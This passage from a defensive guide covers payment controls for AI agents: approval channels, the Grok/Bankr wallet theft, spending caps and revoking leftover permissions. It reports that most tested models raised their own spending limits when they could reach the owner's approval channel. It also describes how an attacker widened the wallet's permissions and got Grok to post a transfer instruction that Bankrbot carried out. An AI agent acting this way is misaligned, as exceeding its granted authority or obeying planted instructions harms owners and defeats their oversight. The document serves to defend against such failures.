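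### An approval channel the agent cannot use

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own spending limit in at least one run when they could reach the owner's approval channel. Approval must therefore come through a channel that the agent cannot use.

The company's agent reads invoices that arrive by email, so it needs its own mailbox, separate from the one that receives approval codes. Circle now tells owners to enter the codes themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. MetaMask sends approval requests by email or to its mobile app, depending on how the owner signed in, and the app is the better choice for this company.

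Breckenridge and colleagues also worked out what a secure approval channel requires. The wallet service should accept every approval an honest owner gives, and nobody should be able to make it accept one the owner did not give. They proved that no protocol can guarantee both if all messages between the owner and the service pass through a computer the agent controls. The owner needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device.

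Approval requires a separate device that can prove to the service that it generated the key that signs the approvals. Otherwise, the service can't distinguish the owner's key from one the agent created. Common authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet this standard. The researchers' prototype, Countersign, uses the security hardware in ordinary phones. The owner approves each request by pressing a button or scanning a fingerprint or face.

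Their threat model assumes that the agent has taken over the owner's whole computer. If the company runs its agent on a separate server, with no access to its staff's devices or accounts, an ordinary approval app may be good enough. The researchers accept that restricted permissions and isolation often work, but consider them a weak foundation. A secure channel also does not ensure that the owner reads a request before approving it, a problem they leave outside their model.

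### The Grok and Bankr case

The theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026 shows the risk of letting strangers widen an agent's permissions. Bankr, which runs the trading bot Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* cites a Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer, who said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's managed Grok's wallet. Bankrbot treated Grok's public replies as payment instructions, and anyone could talk to Grok.

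*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which widened the wallet's transfer permissions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also reports that the attacker sent the token, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker identified it in the wallet beforehand. On a public blockchain, people can usually send a token to an address without the recipient's consent, so outsiders can grant a permission that depends on holding a token. Under Wang's rules, the owner would have had to approve a wider scope with a fingerprint or face scan.

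The attacker then got Grok to post a transfer instruction, and Bankrbot carried it out. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing planted instructions to another, but Bankr's developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. The attack relied on the wider permissions and the missing block, not on a flaw in the blockchain or a stolen signing key.

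Estimates of the loss vary because the wallet held DRB, a small token. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards. 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the outstanding amount as disputed. The recovery depended on the recipient returning the money, which an owner can't count on.

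A modest spending limit would have prevented most of the loss. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, though it is unclear whether Bankr had them in May. Under those limits, the single large transfer would have failed, and draining $150,000 in smaller payments would have taken about 300 days.

A recipient list would have protected Grok's wallet only if the attacker could not add an address to the list. Bankr combines its list with a cooldown period, which gives the owner time to notice an unfamiliar address. Requiring a person to confirm the transfer could also have stopped it, but only if someone was responsible for the wallet.

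Some of Bankr's other controls probably wouldn't have helped. For example, restricting which computers can use an API key, the password a program uses to reach a service, doesn't help when the instruction arrives through a social network. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and it lets owners turn off transactions requested in X replies. The new block covers one known source of instructions, while a spending limit applies to every source. A software update can remove the block or the limit, so an owner should test after each update that a forbidden payment still fails.

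### How long a drain can run

If the limits hold, the loss depends on how quickly someone notices and stops the agent. Under the company's rolling cap, the agent can spend the full $2,000 twice by the end of the first day and fifteen times by the end of the fourteenth. The last column adds a rolling limit of $5,000 a week.

| Time until the agent stops | Most it can lose | Left of $100,000 | Most it can lose with the weekly limit |
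|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4,000 | $96,000 | $4,000 |
| 14 days | $30,000 | $70,000 | $12,000 |

Finding the drain after one day instead of fourteen saves up to $26,000. Halving the daily cap would save $15,000 over the same fourteen days but would also block more legitimate payments. The weekly limit is useful mainly when detection is slow.

A review threshold does little to speed up detection, because nobody reviews payments just below it. With a threshold of $400, the agent could send five payments of $399 a day, so the possible loss over the fourteen days would fall by $75, from $30,000 to $29,925.

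MetaMask's approval check uses the 24-hour total instead, but a drain that stays within the daily limit never triggers it. The company therefore also needs an alert on total spending over a longer period, with a threshold below the hard limit and close to normal spending.

Suppose the agent normally spends $400 a day, or $2,800 a week, and the company asks for an alert when the seven-day total exceeds $4,000. If a drain took the full daily cap of $2,000, the total would reach $4,400 on the first day (six normal days plus $2,000), and the alert would go out that day. A legitimate bill of $1,800 would also trigger the alert, with a total of $4,200. Since an alert blocks nothing, a false alarm only takes someone a few minutes to check, though staff may stop checking if there are too many.

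This alert would still miss a drain of up to $1,200 a week, or about $62,000 a year. To find one that slow, someone has to compare payments with invoices and deliveries. Alerts, like approvals, need a separate channel, because a warning sent to a mailbox the agent manages may never reach anyone.

Restricting an agent to certain hours can help if someone is watching during those hours. Wang's protocol can set such a restriction, for example 9:00 to 21:00, but Wang warns that a misled agent could still spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds of the opening time. The company should therefore start the period when its staff are already at work.

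If nobody answers a request to review a payment, Wang's protocol lets the request expire after 30 minutes by default, and the payment does not go ahead. Blocking the payment is the safer choice for a company that closes at weekends, although some legitimate bills would have to wait until Monday.

Expiry also stops an agent that nobody is watching. Circle's login sessions last 28 days. If a drain began on the first day and nobody noticed, Circle's daily cap would allow a loss of up to $58,000 before the session ended. A seven-day authorization would reduce that to $16,000. AWS ends a payment session when its time or budget runs out, and Cobo ends a pact when it meets a completion condition. An expiry date limits the loss only if a person has to approve the renewal, and that person should check recent payments before approving it.

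### Stopping the agent and undoing its permissions

In *Freeze and revoke*, Cobo compares its two ways to stop an agent. A freeze suspends the agent's access to a wallet, and the owner can lift it without approving anything again. Revocation permanently ends a pact and cancels its API key. Both take effect from the agent's next request. An owner who sees an unfamiliar payment should freeze first, because a freeze is easy to lift after a false alarm, and revoke if the payment turns out to be theft.

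Cobo acknowledges that neither can reverse a payment that has already gone through. A freeze can also leave other people able to take money. In Wang's protocol, it leaves in place token approvals, any transactions the agent has already signed and released, and any money in escrow (held by a third party or contract until a deal is complete).

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* measured how often existing checks miss this kind of leftover authority. Of the 2,130 signed transactions, messages and similar items tested, 1,680 allowed a transfer beyond what the owner had authorized. Simulating what each item was meant to do let 840 of these through, and adding a check for leftover approvals reduced that to 630. The 630 included permissions that lasted longer than the owner intended and signed transactions that someone could still send to the network.

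After stopping the agent and cancelling its key, the company therefore has to deal with several other things:

- **Token approvals.** The company must revoke each one on the blockchain, for every token and spender.
- **Signed messages.** A permit that nobody has used yet remains valid until it expires or the company cancels it.
- **Signed transactions.** Someone may still broadcast one that the agent signed earlier.
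- **Other authorizations.** These include further pacts or delegations, other login sessions, and budgets that the agent passed on to helpers.
- **Changed settings.** The agent may have altered a supplier's address, or someone may have approved a new recipient or a higher limit during the drain.
- **The planted text.** If the email that misled the agent is still in its mailbox or its stored memory, the agent may follow it again after a restart.

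The order matters because revoking an approval is itself a transaction. Bankr advises owners to pause the wallet, revoke the compromised API key, create a new one and review recent transactions before lifting the pause. But the pause blocks every outgoing transaction, presumably including the owner's revocations, while a spender with an existing approval can still collect tokens. So once the agent's key no longer works, the company should lift the pause just long enough to revoke the approvals or move the money out.

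Moving the money to a new wallet with a new key is often simpler than finding every old permission. Approvals and signed transactions from the old wallet can't take funds from the new one. The company must also make sure customers stop paying into the old address, since an unlimited approval would apply to those deposits too.

Bankr gave similar advice after a second attack on May 19, about two weeks after the theft from Grok's wallet. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. Bankr halted all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to cover the losses. It told affected users to create a new wallet on a clean device and move their remaining funds to it, or to revoke existing approvals if they couldn't.

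The cause was disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, suspected that the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankrbot. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys. If so, Bankr could not have stopped further theft by pausing transactions, and users could have protected their money only by moving it to a wallet with a new key.
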